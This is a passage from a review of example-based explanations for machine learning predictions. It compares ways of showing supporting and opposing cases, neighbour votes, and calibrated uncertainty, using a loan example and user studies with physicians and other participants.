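A filter can find agreeing cases for almost any prediction, including a wrong one. Suppose the bank raises its cut-off, so that income must exceed debt by 1.3 instead of 1. The model would decline the query applicant, and the filter would show A, C and D followed by other declined applicants. After filtering, the agreement rate is always 100%, whichever decision the model makes, so the loan officer can no longer use it to tell a close decision from a clear one.

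Users may lose the opposing cases when they most want them. In *CheXplain* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020), 39 physicians who refer patients for X-rays answered questions about an imagined AI radiologist. They said they would be more likely to need an explanation if they thought the AI was wrong or weren't sure who was right. A filter would then hide the physician's own diagnosis, just as it would hide P01's answer in the bird task.

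Typical examples resemble the query case less closely than filtered neighbours do, so they are less likely to make the prediction look better supported than it is, but they may not help users judge that case. In the loan example, an approved applicant whose income exceeds their debt by 3 shows a clear approval, but doesn't help the officer judge whether a difference of 1.2 should be enough.

Users may also misunderstand what a typical example is. Most participants in the interviews by Jin and colleagues mistook the typical examples for similar ones, and only a few realised that, as P20 put it, "you're getting the average". An interviewer had already explained the cards, so a caption may not be enough. A user who believes the examples are the closest available cases could take an ordinary difference from the query case as a sign that the prediction is wrong.

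Variation within a class makes this mistake more likely. If the typical example is a brightly coloured male, a user might reject a correct prediction for a dull female of the same species. Several examples per class can help, and Jin and colleagues recommend showing different variations. P06 saw pictures with different colours and worked out that they might show the male and female of one bird. But a user who doesn't work this out may find the pictures as puzzling as a set with mixed predictions, because examples with the same prediction look like different species.

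The same problem can arise in medicine, where a mild and a severe case of one condition may look very different. Typical examples of a single diagnosis would not show a physician where that diagnosis stops applying. Xie and colleagues designed their chest X-ray tool with three physicians, and one of its eight features uses contrasting examples to calibrate findings in a specific region of the image.

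### Reporting the omitted cases

A designer could answer the main objection to filtering by stating how many closer cases the software skipped. The loan officer would see the five approved applicants and a note such as "The model declined five other applicants who are closer to this one than the last example shown". If the filter shows $k$ cases after skipping $s$, the agreement rate for the whole search is

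$$\frac{k}{k + s}$$

For the loan example, this is 5/10, or 0.5. For an applicant far from the boundary, $s$ would usually be zero, so the note would not appear. The note therefore restores the warning without putting conflicting outcomes among the examples.

Limiting the search would also help. If the software looks only at the 20 closest cases and finds two with the predicted outcome, it can show those two and explain why there are no more. Without a limit, it might fill the display with cases that have little in common with the query. Designers who use typical examples can run a neighbour search in the background and report what share of the neighbours had the predicted outcome.

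The experiment by Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen gives some reason to doubt that a number is enough. Participants saw a confidence score, which was the share of the 20 neighbours with the predicted label, so they already had a measure of how many disagreed. Those who saw the filtered neighbours still accepted two-thirds of the wrong bird predictions. But this is a weak test of the proposal, because the screen showed the share as a confidence percentage, not as a count of similar birds from other species. The neighbours may also have agreed with many of the wrong predictions, and then even a clear count would not have warned participants.

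A count also leaves out the details of the skipped cases. The officer would know that the model had declined five similar people, but not that the closest of them, applicant A, had a slightly lower income and slightly more debt than the query applicant. The officer would need to be able to open the skipped cases to check whether those differences justify the decision.

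## Showing opposing cases side by side

A designer can keep a case with the opposite outcome on the screen and state why it is there. In the loan example, the model approves the query applicant, declines the nearest past applicant, A, and approves the next nearest, B. Instead of listing A and B as two similar cases, the interface can give each a role:

| | A: closest applicant the model declined | Query applicant | B: closest applicant the model approved |
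|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $57,000 | $60,000 | $63,000 |
| Debt | $49,000 | $48,000 | $46,000 |
| Model's decision | Declined | Approved | Approved |

The loan officer can see directly that the query applicant earns $3,000 more than A and owes $1,000 less, and that B earns $3,000 more than the query applicant and owes $2,000 less. Higher incomes and lower debts go with approval, and the query applicant falls between A and B on both.

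The officer still needs to see the model's decision in the middle column because, with two possible outcomes, the same two cases appear whichever way the model decides, and only their roles change.

Every such display contains one case of each kind, as in Wang and Yin's study, so the officer can tell that a decision was close only from the size of the differences. Here the differences from A in income and debt add up to just $4,000.

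### Finding the nearest unlike neighbour

The nearest unlike neighbour is the closest stored case with a different outcome, so the designer has to decide which outcome to compare. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the stored case's ground-truth label, $y_i$:

$$\arg\min_{x_i \in S} \; d(x_i, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i \neq f(x)$$

This search always returns a real case, so it avoids the unrealistic cases that can result when a method invents a contrast. But a stored case's label can differ from the query's prediction even when the model predicted the same outcome for both. In set A of the diabetes example, the formula could return the patient labelled "healthy" as a contrast, although the model predicted diabetes for that patient too. The user would see one of the model's mistakes instead of a case where its decision changes.

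Whether the cases show labels or predictions also affects what users can infer. Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham (2004) argue in *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation* that similar cases with different outcomes are informative because the features that differ must account for the difference in outcome, unless the data are noisy. That exception matters for labels, which can be wrong or depend on missing information, but not for an ordinary classifier's predictions, so predictions are better for explaining the model.

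A pair is easiest to interpret when the two cases differ on only one or two features, but such pairs may be scarce. Keane and Smyth (2020) found that many commonly used datasets contain few good counterfactual cases. When there are more than two classes, the closest case from a different class may also belong to one that doesn't interest the user. P01, who wanted to see their own answer among the birds, would need to choose the contrasting species.

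### Comparing the features

Jin and colleagues advise designers to let users compare the features of examples side by side. This shows users where two cases differ, but not which differences count for or against the prediction.

McSherry addressed this in 2004 for case-based reasoning (CBR), which solves new problems by reusing the solutions to stored ones. *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities* (Gates and Leake, 2021) describes the method as listing which features of the nearest cases support a prediction and which oppose it. *Cases are King* (Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, 2023) gives the reasoning behind it: sharing a feature that counts against an outcome makes two cases more similar, but may not strengthen the conclusion.

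A common way to sort features into the two lists is the weight of evidence:

$$W = \log \frac{P(\text{value} \mid \text{approved})}{P(\text{value} \mid \text{declined})}$$

A positive weight supports approval and a negative one opposes it. Suppose 40% of approved applicants and 80% of declined applicants owed more than $45,000. Debt above that amount is half as common among approved applicants, so its weight is negative. The query applicant and B both owe more than $45,000, which makes B a closer match but is not a reason to approve either of them. From the list, the officer would see that the query applicant's debt counted against approval and that something else, presumably income, outweighed it.

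This method has its own weakness when it weighs each feature separately. The loan model subtracts debt from income, so a debt of $48,000 is a serious problem for someone who earns $50,000 and a minor one for someone who earns $200,000. A list with one fixed line for debt would not show this difference.

Zhang and colleagues avoid fixed lines by changing one feature at a time and recording how the model's output changes. Their method starts from a stored case and moves in steps towards the query case. Applied to the loan example, it could give the following sequence:

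| Step, starting from A | Income | Debt | Probability of approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | $57,000 | $49,000 | 0.45 | Declined |
| Raise income by $3,000 | $60,000 | $49,000 | 0.52 | Approved |
| Lower debt by $1,000 | $60,000 | $48,000 | 0.55 | Approved |

The officer can see that the extra income is enough to change the decision. If the debt were lowered first, the probability would rise only to 0.48, and the model would still decline the applicant until the income rose. The intermediate applicants are invented, but each differs from the last in only one way.

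In user studies by Zhang and colleagues, people estimated values, such as the price of a house, more accurately with stepwise adjustments than with unadjusted examples, a linear regression or adjustments that assumed straight-line effects. This benefit may not carry over to examples with opposing classes, because a price can change a little at each step, whereas a class may stay the same for several steps and then switch. Showing the probability at each step, as in the table, would make the two tasks more alike.

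### Supporting cases nearer the boundary

A designer can also choose a supporting case that hints at where the decision would change. Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) argue in *Explanation oriented retrieval* that the nearest neighbour is often not the most convincing example. They prefer a case with the same outcome that lies between the query case and the decision boundary.

Suppose a new applicant earns $80,000 and owes $50,000, and the loan model approves them with a probability of 0.88. If the model also approved a past applicant who earned $72,000 and owed $54,000, a weaker candidate on both counts, approving the new applicant seems more reasonable. A past applicant who earned $82,000 and owed $49,000 would be more similar to the new one but a less persuasive example, because the model might have approved that person and still declined someone slightly weaker.

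Explanation-oriented retrieval gives a score of zero to stored cases with a different outcome from the one predicted for the query. It scores the rest by

$$U(x_i) = \frac{\sum_r w_r \, u_r(x_i, x)}{\sum_r w_r}$$

where $w_r$ is the weight of feature $r$ and $u_r$ measures how useful the stored case's value on that feature is as support. An expert defines $u_r$ as a curve. Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, give the example of a drinker whom the system predicts to be over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The curve for units of alcohol is high for people who drank less than this drinker and were still over the limit, and low for people who drank more. It falls again, gently, for people who drank far less, because they have less in common with the query case.

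In an early test, an expert preferred the case chosen by this method to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the exception, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query case. However, experts have to define a separate curve for every combination of feature and class, which is a lot of work.

Cummins and Bridge developed a method that takes less work and uses the nearest unlike neighbour to choose which case to show. In its simplest version, the software shows the case most similar to that neighbour among those whose outcome matches the prediction. Users see only this supporting case, so they have no mixed set to interpret. The researchers asked 30 staff and students which of two cases better convinced them of a drink-driving prediction. Twenty-seven preferred the case from the simple version, two preferred the one chosen with expert curves, and one had no preference.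 Every prediction in this test was correct, so the result shows which examples were more persuasive but not whether they helped people notice mistakes.

The original loan applicant shows a limit of both methods. This applicant's income exceeds their debt by $12,000, and the model requires $10,000. An approved applicant with a lower income and a higher debt could therefore differ from the query applicant by at most $2,000 in total. The records contain no such person, because that person would be closer to the query applicant than A, the closest case. The signpost method would pick B, who is farther from the boundary than the query applicant and so can't be used to argue that a weaker candidate also succeeded. Supporting cases nearer the boundary are thus hardest to find for close decisions, which are also the most likely to have mixed neighbours.

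Cummins and Bridge also warn that noisy cases, meaning those with errors, tend to lie at the edge of their class, where these methods select cases. For uncertain predictions, they suggest showing a supporting case for each closely competing outcome and highlighting the strengths and weaknesses of each. This would bring opposing cases back into the display.

### Sorting training cases by influence

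*AIDE* assigns roles by how each training case affected the model, instead of by distance alone. It builds on influence functions, which estimate how the model's error on the query case would change without a given training case. A case has positive influence and supports the prediction if the error would be higher without it, and opposes the prediction if the error would be lower. The method then compares each case's label with the predicted class, which gives four groups. The loan cases in the table are invented.

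| Group | Influence | Label, against the prediction | Possible case for an approved applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Positive | Same | An approved applicant with similar finances |
| Support by contrast | Positive | Different | A declined applicant with a low income, from whom the model learned that income matters |
| Oppose | Negative | Different | A declined applicant with almost the same finances |
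| Oppose by contrast | Negative | Same | An approved applicant with a low income, from whom the model learned that income matters less |

This separates two kinds of opposing case that a nearest-unlike-neighbour search would treat alike. One declined applicant may show why the model approved the query applicant, while another may be evidence that the approval was wrong.

The software keeps only cases with an unusually strong influence. It then chooses a few from each group, balancing influence, similarity to the query case and variety. Similarity matters because mislabelled or odd training cases can influence many predictions even when they have little in common with the cases being predicted.

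The display shows different groups depending on what the user wants to understand: the two supporting groups for a correct prediction, "support" contrasted with "oppose" for an ambiguous one, and all four groups for a wrong one. In one test, a model had classified a photograph of a fish as a dog, and every image in the "support" and "oppose" groups included people. The researchers suspected that the model associated people with dogs, and they found other misclassified photographs of fish with people. Showing only similar dogs would have given them less reason to suspect this, because people would have appeared only beside dogs.

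The researchers also asked 33 volunteers, ranging from master's students to professors, to rate the method. All agreed that contrast improved their understanding. However, they had all received a detailed introduction to the method, and the study did not compare it with an alternative display.

The ratings also suggest that four groups may be too many. Among participants who knew more about machine learning, 94% found the two-group explanation of a correct prediction clear, and 81% found the four-group explanation of a wrong prediction clear. Among those who knew less, the share who found them clear fell from 87% to 66%. The two explanations were for different photographs, so the number of groups may not be the only cause. The method requires access to the training data and the model's internal settings, and the researchers tested it only on problems with two classes.

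### How people rate a case and its opposite

Gates and colleagues compared the nearest unlike neighbour with other displays. Each of their 89 participants saw 12 predictions about whether someone leaving a pub was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The system drew on 85 recorded drinkers, described by gender, frame size, amount drunk, meal eaten and length of stay. Participants saw each of four displays three times:

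- the nearest case alone
- the nearest case with a table of similarities and differences
- the nearest case with a written comparison
- the nearest case and the nearest unlike neighbour

They then rated, on five-point scales, whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the system's decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions. The pair of cases scored lowest, although the researchers had expected the opposing case to help people judge how far the nearest case applied. The table below shows how far the pair's average rating fell below each alternative's, using the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

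| Alternative display | Good information | Convincing | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest case alone | No clear difference | 0.30 (p = 0.026) | 0.26 (p = 0.032) |
| Nearest case with a table | 0.40 (p = 0.002) | 0.37 (p = 0.004) | 0.32 (p = 0.004) |
| Nearest case with a written comparison | 0.37 (p = 0.002) | No clear difference | 0.25 (p = 0.018) |

These differences are modest, and people rated all four displays positively on average. When the researchers controlled for wrong predictions and for how similar the nearest case was, the pair scored significantly lower than every alternative on all three measures.

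The pair's lower ratings for trust and convincingness don't mean it was a worse explanation. About half of the predictions were wrong, and participants weren't told which. An explanation that made people doubt the wrong predictions would have been useful, but it would also have lowered the average rating. The statistical controls show that the pair scored lower overall, but not whether the drop was larger when the prediction was wrong. Participants also made no decisions that the researchers could score.

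The low rating for good information is harder to defend, since participants were judging whether the display helped them assess the system. But the pair had no table of differences, so participants had to compare three people on five features by themselves. The loan example and the advice from Jin and colleagues would suggest adding such a table, but Gates and colleagues did not test a pair with one.

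An earlier medical study gives some support to the idea that opposing cases are most useful when a prediction is doubtful. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, Doyle and Cunningham (2006) tested a system that advises on patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children. The system explained its recommendation with a past patient's case that supported it, text that highlighted relevant features and an estimate of its confidence. Practitioners found the system more useful with this explanation.

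Gates and colleagues also report that nearest unlike neighbours had little effect overall, but that people found them useful when they thought the recommendation was wrong. This matches P01's reason for wanting to see other birds. It also suggests that an average over all predictions, such as the one in the pub study, could hide a benefit for the doubtful ones.

A designer might show the opposing case only when there is reason to doubt the prediction. Gates and Leake describe a system from 2005 that did this. It normally showed one supporting case. When its confidence fell below a threshold, it added an opposing case and described how the features of both cases affected the prediction. Only 12 people took part in the evaluation.

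### Look-alikes from other classes

A much larger study, *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019), tested opposing examples after users had seen a system fail. It used QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and software tries to recognise it. The 1,150 users received either "normative" examples, which were other people's drawings of the intended object, or "comparative" examples, which were similar drawings from other classes. Someone who had tried to draw a cat might see typical cats as normative examples, or dogs or rabbits that looked like their drawing as comparative examples.

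When the software failed to recognise a drawing, users who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve users' impressions. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the software's limitations and may have surprised people.

As in the pub study, a less favourable impression may have been more accurate. Zhang and colleagues cite the QuickDraw study as evidence that comparative examples reveal an AI system's limitations better. That may be a disadvantage for a designer who wants people to enjoy a drawing game, but it could be the main reason to show opposing cases at a bank that wants its loan officers to catch mistakes.

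These users also had an advantage over the loan officer. They knew what they had drawn, so they could recognise a rabbit as a wrong answer without a caption. Participants in the bird task of the EUCA interviews did not have this advantage, and some had trouble with the counterfactual examples, although participants often chose them to tell similar birds apart. A picture of a different species helps a learner who knows it is the alternative, but a learner who doesn't know this could mistake it for another bird of the predicted species or for the answer.

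### Evidence from decisions

Ratings can't measure whether opposing cases help people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. The most encouraging result comes from the bird experiment by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, where people did better when shown five candidate species instead of one. Each image stood for a possible answer to the same question, so its role was clear. Wang and Yin's pairs of examples gave much less favourable results.

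Bird images let people compare many visual details at once, while the records of defendants and forests in Wang and Yin's study required them to compare separate facts. This difference could affect how well opposing cases work, so neither study alone shows whether they generally help.

Ahn (2025) considers contrastive explanations more broadly, including for people denied a loan by an AI system, and argues that earlier results conflict because researchers paid too little attention to how people think and to their situation. That would fit the pattern here, where people valued an opposing case when they already doubted the recommendation, but the pair lowered average ratings across all participants and predictions.

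A direct test would keep the query case, its prediction and the supporting case the same, and vary only whether people also saw a captioned opposing case with a table of differences. The researchers would need to report accuracy separately for right and wrong predictions, because an opposing case that made people reject both kinds equally often would only have made them more sceptical. If people rejected more of the wrong predictions and still accepted the right ones, the opposing case would have helped them judge the model.

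## Treating the mixture as a vote and a sign of uncertainty

An interface can also keep the whole mixed set and count the predictions in it, instead of picking one supporting and one opposing applicant. For example, it could show that the model approved two of the five most similar applicants and declined three. This would give the loan officer a single figure, but only a rough guide to how close the decision was, because the model doesn't decide by counting similar applicants.

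### Counting the votes

In a simple vote, every neighbour counts equally. If $y_j$ is the outcome of neighbour $j$, the share of votes for outcome $c$ is

$$v_c = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[y_j = c]$$

and the outcome with the largest share wins. A weighted vote gives closer neighbours more influence, usually by dividing each vote by the distance $d_j$ from the query case:

$$v_c^w = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{d_j} \, \mathbf{1}[y_j = c]}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{d_j}}$$

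A neighbour identical to the query case has a distance of zero, which makes its weight undefined. In *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) replace the zero with a very small number.

In the loan example, the weights come out as follows.

| Neighbour | Distance | Share of the total weight | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
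| A | 0.32 | 25.7% | Declined |
| B | 0.36 | 22.5% | Approved |
| C | 0.41 | 19.7% | Declined |
| D | 0.50 | 16.2% | Declined |
| E | 0.51 | 15.9% | Approved |

Approval gets 40% of the simple vote and 38% of the weighted one, but the model gave the query applicant a 55% probability and approved the loan. A vote display would therefore wrongly suggest a rejection, the same conclusion an officer would reach by following the majority, even with votes weighted by distance.

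Part of the gap arises because a vote ignores how close each prediction was. The model gave A a 0.45 probability of approval and C a 0.48 probability, yet each counts as a full vote against. Averaging the five neighbours' probabilities gives a little over 0.52, which is much closer to the model's 0.55. However, a designer who can obtain those probabilities can also obtain the 0.55 and show it directly.

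### Letting the neighbours decide

A vote display is accurate if the model computes its prediction from the cases on the screen. Su, Li and Lease (2024), in *Wrapper Boxes*, build such a model from an existing neural network. They train the network as usual and take the embedding of each training case from the layer before the output. They then replace the network's last step with a simple, transparent classifier that predicts from these embeddings. In one version, this classifier is plain k-NN with $k = 5$, so a 3–2 split among the neighbours' ground-truth labels is the reason for the prediction.

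Su and colleagues tested three language models on recognising toxic statements and on judging how one sentence relates to another. Taking a vote among five neighbours changed accuracy only slightly, by between −0.8 and +1.0 percentage points. But the kinds of error can change even when accuracy barely does. With one of the models, accuracy on the toxicity task rose from 82.8% to 83.7%, while the share of toxic statements it caught fell from 73.9% to 68.3%.

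The larger drawback is lower fidelity to the original network. Su and colleagues stress that the neighbours explain the new classifier, which can disagree with the network it came from. If the bank's records matched the outcomes in the table, a five-neighbour classifier would decline the query applicant whom the loan model approved. The bank could not use those neighbours to explain the loan model's approval. It would have to let the new classifier make the decisions, which would change the outcome for some applicants.

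The display must also include every case that voted. Suppose the five neighbours, from nearest to farthest, are approved, approved, declined, declined and declined. The majority vote is to decline, but a screen with room for only the nearest three shows two approvals and one decline. Su and colleagues suggest choosing the nearest cases whose majority matches the prediction. This removes the contradiction but hides some of the evidence against the prediction, as a filter does. A designer could instead let only three cases vote and show all three, though this might make the predictions less accurate. Su and colleagues have not tested any of these options on users.

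Five visible votes also don't show how strongly the surrounding data supports a prediction. If someone deletes a neighbour from the training data, the next closest case takes its place, so a unanimous vote could be fragile if many opposing cases lie just beyond the fifth. Su and colleagues measured this by deleting supporting neighbours, nearest first, until the prediction changed. The median was 211 deletions out of 6,980 training cases for the toxic statements, and about 78 out of roughly 549,000 for the sentence pairs.

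### Weights that add up to the prediction

A vote is a special case of a more general kind of explanation, which gives each training example a weight $w_i$ so that the weighted labels add up to the prediction:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i \, y_i$$

With labels of 1 for "approved" and 0 for "declined", the sum is the approval share. Dong and colleagues apply this to image networks by giving each of the $k$ nearest neighbours a weight of $1/k$ and every other training image zero. They mention distance-based weights as a possible extension. On handwritten digits, their classifier was more accurate than the original network when the embeddings came from any layer except the top one. As with wrapper boxes, though, the explanation is exact only if the neighbour-based classifier replaces the network.

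Random forests need no replacement. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts cases into groups, called leaves, by a series of questions such as "Is the income above $56,500?" A tree's prediction for a new case is the share of each label among the training cases in the same leaf, and the forest averages the trees. Boström (2023), in *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, uses the fact that this average is already a weighted sum of labels. For a forest of $s$ trees, the weight of training case $i$ is

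$$w_i = \frac{1}{s} \sum_{t=1}^{s} \frac{b_{i,t}}{\sum_j b_{j,t}}$$

where $b_{i,t}$ is the number of times that case $i$ occurs in the leaf that the query case reaches in tree $t$. It can occur more than once because each tree trains on a random sample that may include duplicates.

Suppose the bank used a forest of two trees. In one, the query applicant lands in a leaf with A and B, so each has half of that tree's vote. In the other, the leaf contains A, B, C, E and another approved applicant, F, so each has a fifth. Averaged over both trees, A and B have weights of 0.35, while C, E and F have 0.1. The weights of the approved applicants, B, E and F, add up to 0.55, which is the forest's probability of approval. The mixed set accounts for the whole calculation, and leaving out the declined applicants, A and C, would omit 0.45 of the weight.

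Real forests use far more examples. On a dataset of 4,200 chemical compounds sorted into two classes, Boström found that a forest of 100 trees used an average of about 566 training examples per prediction, and a forest of 1,000 trees used about 1,800. Because that is too many for a user to read, Boström keeps only the examples with the largest weights, rescales those weights to add up to 1, and predicts from those examples alone. The explanation remains exact because it shows every example the new prediction uses. In experiments, this greatly reduced the number of examples without reducing performance. Individual predictions can still change. In the two-tree forest, keeping only A and B would turn a 55% approval into a tie.

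Users may also misread the weights as showing how much the prediction would change if a label were corrected. *AXIL* (2023) proves that predictions from decision trees and random forests are weighted sums of the training labels as long as the structure of the trees stays fixed. But the labels also helped determine that structure, so if the bank corrected A's label to "approved" and retrained the forest, the probability would not necessarily rise by 0.35.

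### Why a share of neighbours is not a probability

Showing that 40% of the neighbours have an outcome can lead users to read that share as a 40% chance. This is safe only if the shares are calibrated, meaning that an outcome with a 40% share turns out to be correct about 40% of the time. The voting formulas don't ensure this.

Like the agreement rate, the share depends on the choice of $k$. With five neighbours, the share in a simple vote can take only six values. A weighted vote allows more values but ignores how far away the neighbours are overall. If every distance in the loan example were ten times as large, all the weights would shrink by the same factor and approval would still get 38%. An applicant unlike anyone in the records could get a unanimous vote.

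Neighbours can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the case, such as a distance measure that ignores information the model uses. Training can have the opposite effect and make neighbours agree more often than they should, because a network learns to separate its training cases by label, and their embeddings may therefore form neater groups than those of new cases.

The model's probability isn't necessarily a better guide than the vote. Papernot and McDaniel point out that neural networks often assign high probabilities to wrong answers when an input is unlike the training data. A gap between the vote and the model's probability therefore doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

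Papernot and McDaniel calibrate neighbour votes against held-out cases whose labels are known. For each possible label, they count the query case's neighbours that have a different label, adding the counts across all layers of the network. They then calculate the share of held-out cases that had at least as many neighbours disagreeing with their true label. They predict the label with the largest share and call that share the prediction's "credibility".

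In a one-layer version of the loan example, two neighbours count against "declined" and three count against "approved". Suppose that, of 100 held-out applicants, 10 had at least two neighbours with a different label from their own, and 4 had at least three. The prediction would be "declined", with a credibility of only 0.10, because such a divided neighbourhood is rare in this data. If the numbers were 60 and 30 instead, the same 3–2 split would be common and the credibility would be 0.60.

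A calibrated method can also produce a list of possible labels. *DANCE* (2026) starts with every distinct label among a query case's neighbours and uses held-out cases to decide how many neighbours to include. For a 90% guarantee, it has to include enough neighbours that the true label appears for about nine in ten held-out cases. A bird recogniser could then show "finch or indigo bunting" and state how often such lists include the right species. The guarantee depends on new cases coming from the same population as the held-out ones, and it applies on average, so lists for unusual birds could omit the right species more often.

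### Do people read neighbours as votes?

Weerts and colleagues designed a vote-like display for analysts who check transactions that a model has flagged as possible fraud. A scatter plot places similar past transactions around the flagged one and colours them by ground-truth label. If many of the closest transactions were false alarms, the analyst has a reason to doubt the new alert.

To test the design, the researchers simulated analysts whose confidence in an alert equalled the simple or weighted vote. They then compared how well that confidence and the model's own score ranked real fraud above false alarms. The votes often worked best when the software measured similarity by how much each feature contributed to the model's output. Fraud analysts at a major Dutch bank also found the display useful and easy to use. But the simulation assumes that people add up the neighbours' votes, so it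 can't show whether they do.

Users may at least become more cautious. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), participants predicted what a classifier would decide and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Those who saw similarity-based explanations were slightly less confident on average than a control group (4.75 against 4.89). They were also more accurate than the control group at any given level of confidence. The comparison doesn't separate mixed from unanimous neighbours, so it can't show whether disagreement among the neighbours caused the caution.

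### Fifty neighbours for one heartbeat

In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tested a display that presents disagreement among neighbours as a sign of uncertainty. Their neural network sorts recordings of single heartbeats into four classes: normal, supraventricular ectopic, ventricular ectopic, and fusion beats, which combine a normal and a ventricular ectopic beat. It was 98.3% accurate on test data, but only about 70% on the two rarest classes.

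For each heartbeat, the software finds the 50 training cases with the closest embeddings and shows them in three ways:

- A histogram counts the neighbours with each ground-truth label.
- A row of coloured dots, one per neighbour, runs from most to least similar.
- A plot lays the neighbours' signals on top of each other. It starts with the five closest, and the user can select any other stretch of dots.

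The researchers considered spacing the dots by distance but decided that distances between embeddings would mean nothing to a physician. Users can also stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the heartbeat in an editor, designed with advice from a cardiologist, and see how the neighbours change.

Eleven physicians and three final-year medical students used the neighbour display, the neighbour display with the editor, and a baseline. The baseline gave the predicted class and its probability, and highlighted the parts of the signal that mattered most to the prediction. In each condition, participants thought aloud while classifying 12 heartbeats. The prediction was wrong for four of them. The table shows how often participants agreed with the prediction; the rest of the time they disagreed or were unsure.

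| Prediction | Feature highlights | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

When shown feature highlights, participants accepted wrong predictions at least as often as correct ones. When shown neighbours, they accepted far fewer wrong predictions and no fewer correct ones, which is what a useful warning should achieve. They often responded to a wrong prediction by asking for more information about the signal or the patient before answering, rather than rejecting it outright. The editor made little further difference to these rates.

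The think-aloud recordings suggest why the baseline did so badly. Seven participants leaned towards the right class and then persuaded themselves it was wrong. One began to call a heartbeat abnormal, noticed that the prediction was "normal", and found features that seemed to justify that prediction.

### How physicians resolved a split

Suresh and colleagues illustrate the display with a heartbeat that has 30 supraventricular neighbours and 20 normal ones. The histogram alone suggests a 60–40 vote. But only three of the 15 closest neighbours are normal, and their signals look much like those of the other 12. Most of the 15 farthest are normal, and these have a higher T-wave, a spike near the start of these recordings. So the choice seems to depend partly on whether the new heartbeat has a pronounced T-wave. A physician who sees no pronounced T-wave can choose "supraventricular" with more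 confidence. One who can't tell now knows which feature to examine and may order another test.

Participants reasoned in the same way. Faced with another split between normal and supraventricular neighbours, P5 looked for a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike. Only the normal neighbours had one, so P5 took the split to mean that the P-wave in the new heartbeat was unclear.

For a different heartbeat, most of the neighbours were normal, but P14 noticed that "the normal ones don't look so similar". The normal neighbours had a P-wave, while the new heartbeat and its supraventricular neighbours did not. P14 correctly overruled the majority. Counting the neighbours or filtering out those outside the majority class would have led P14 to the wrong answer. Eight of the 14 participants used their medical knowledge in this way to make sense of mixed neighbours.

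A split could also increase trust. P4 was torn between the same two classes that appeared among the neighbours, said the split "makes me feel better", and planned further tests. P8 expected to find ventricular ectopic heartbeats near a fusion beat, given how the classes are related. In both cases, the mixture matched a difficulty the physician already recognised.

All participants gave less weight to the prediction when the overlaid signals varied a lot. A vote count would also miss this variation, which is different from a mixture of labels. Neighbours with the same label can have very different shapes, and neighbours with different labels can look almost identical.

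### Reasons for caution about the heartbeat study

The difference in agreement with wrong predictions is large, but it comes from only four heartbeats per condition. The 14 participants made 56 decisions in each condition, and accepted the wrong prediction in about 41 with feature highlights and 27 with neighbours. Agreement also varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 23 and 27 percentage points. A few unusually obvious or misleading heartbeats could account for part of the gap.

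The two conditions also defined the prediction differently. With feature highlights, it was the class the network rated most probable. With neighbours, it was the most common label among the 50, so the display explained a neighbour-based classifier much like a wrapper box. The mistakes therefore differed too. When the most common label is wrong, a sizeable minority of neighbours may well have the right one, and participants could see this in the histogram. When the network itself is wrong, the neighbours might all have the same wrong label.

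The baseline also stated a single answer at the top of the screen, while the neighbour display showed a distribution. With the neighbour display, participants accepted fewer wrong answers but no fewer correct ones. The lack of a single answer probably doesn't explain this result alone, since it would have made participants accept fewer correct answers too.

Some participants were as puzzled as the lay participants in the EUCA interviews. P2 thought that neighbours labelled "ventricular ectopic" looked normal and said, "I don't know what to make of this". The labellers had seen the heartbeats before and after the one they were labelling, but the network and the participants could not. P2 later guessed something like this, and P6 wanted to know the basis for the labels. A note explaining how the data was labelled could have helped them both.

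Rare classes caused a different problem. Supraventricular heartbeats made up only 2.7% of the data, so there weren't always enough similar ones to fill the list, and the neighbours sometimes looked nothing like the new heartbeat. No participant suspected a shortage of examples, but they understood when the researchers explained it afterwards. Suresh and colleagues therefore recommend telling users how the training data is distributed. A vote display could show the number of stored cases in each class on a line under the histogram.

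The most important limit may be that the physicians in the study knew enough to look at a split and name the feature that separated the two groups. Someone learning to identify birds may not know whether the beak or the wing matters, so a histogram of species could be just another list of possible answers to them. The medical students in the study had a similar difficulty with the editor because they often didn't know enough to think of a change worth testing.

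### Explaining the uncertainty itself

Physicians used the neighbours to find out why a prediction was uncertain. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, try to give the reason directly, without neighbours. Their method trains a second network to reconstruct the input from the embedding. If the reconstruction is poor, the input probably differs from the training data, and the prediction deserves less trust. The uncertainty score adds up the error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance to the prediction:

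$$\sigma(x) = \sum_r \omega_r \left| x^{(r)} - \hat{x}^{(r)} \right|$$

Here $\hat{x}^{(r)}$ is the reconstructed value of feature $r$ and $\omega_r$ is its importance. Each term measures how much one feature adds to the uncertainty. In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man. The uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the feature "smoker". An oncologist said that a yes-or-no answer was not enough and that the model needed data on how much he smoked. A user could have found the same gap in the data from a mixed set of neighbours, but only by checking the records of similar smokers.

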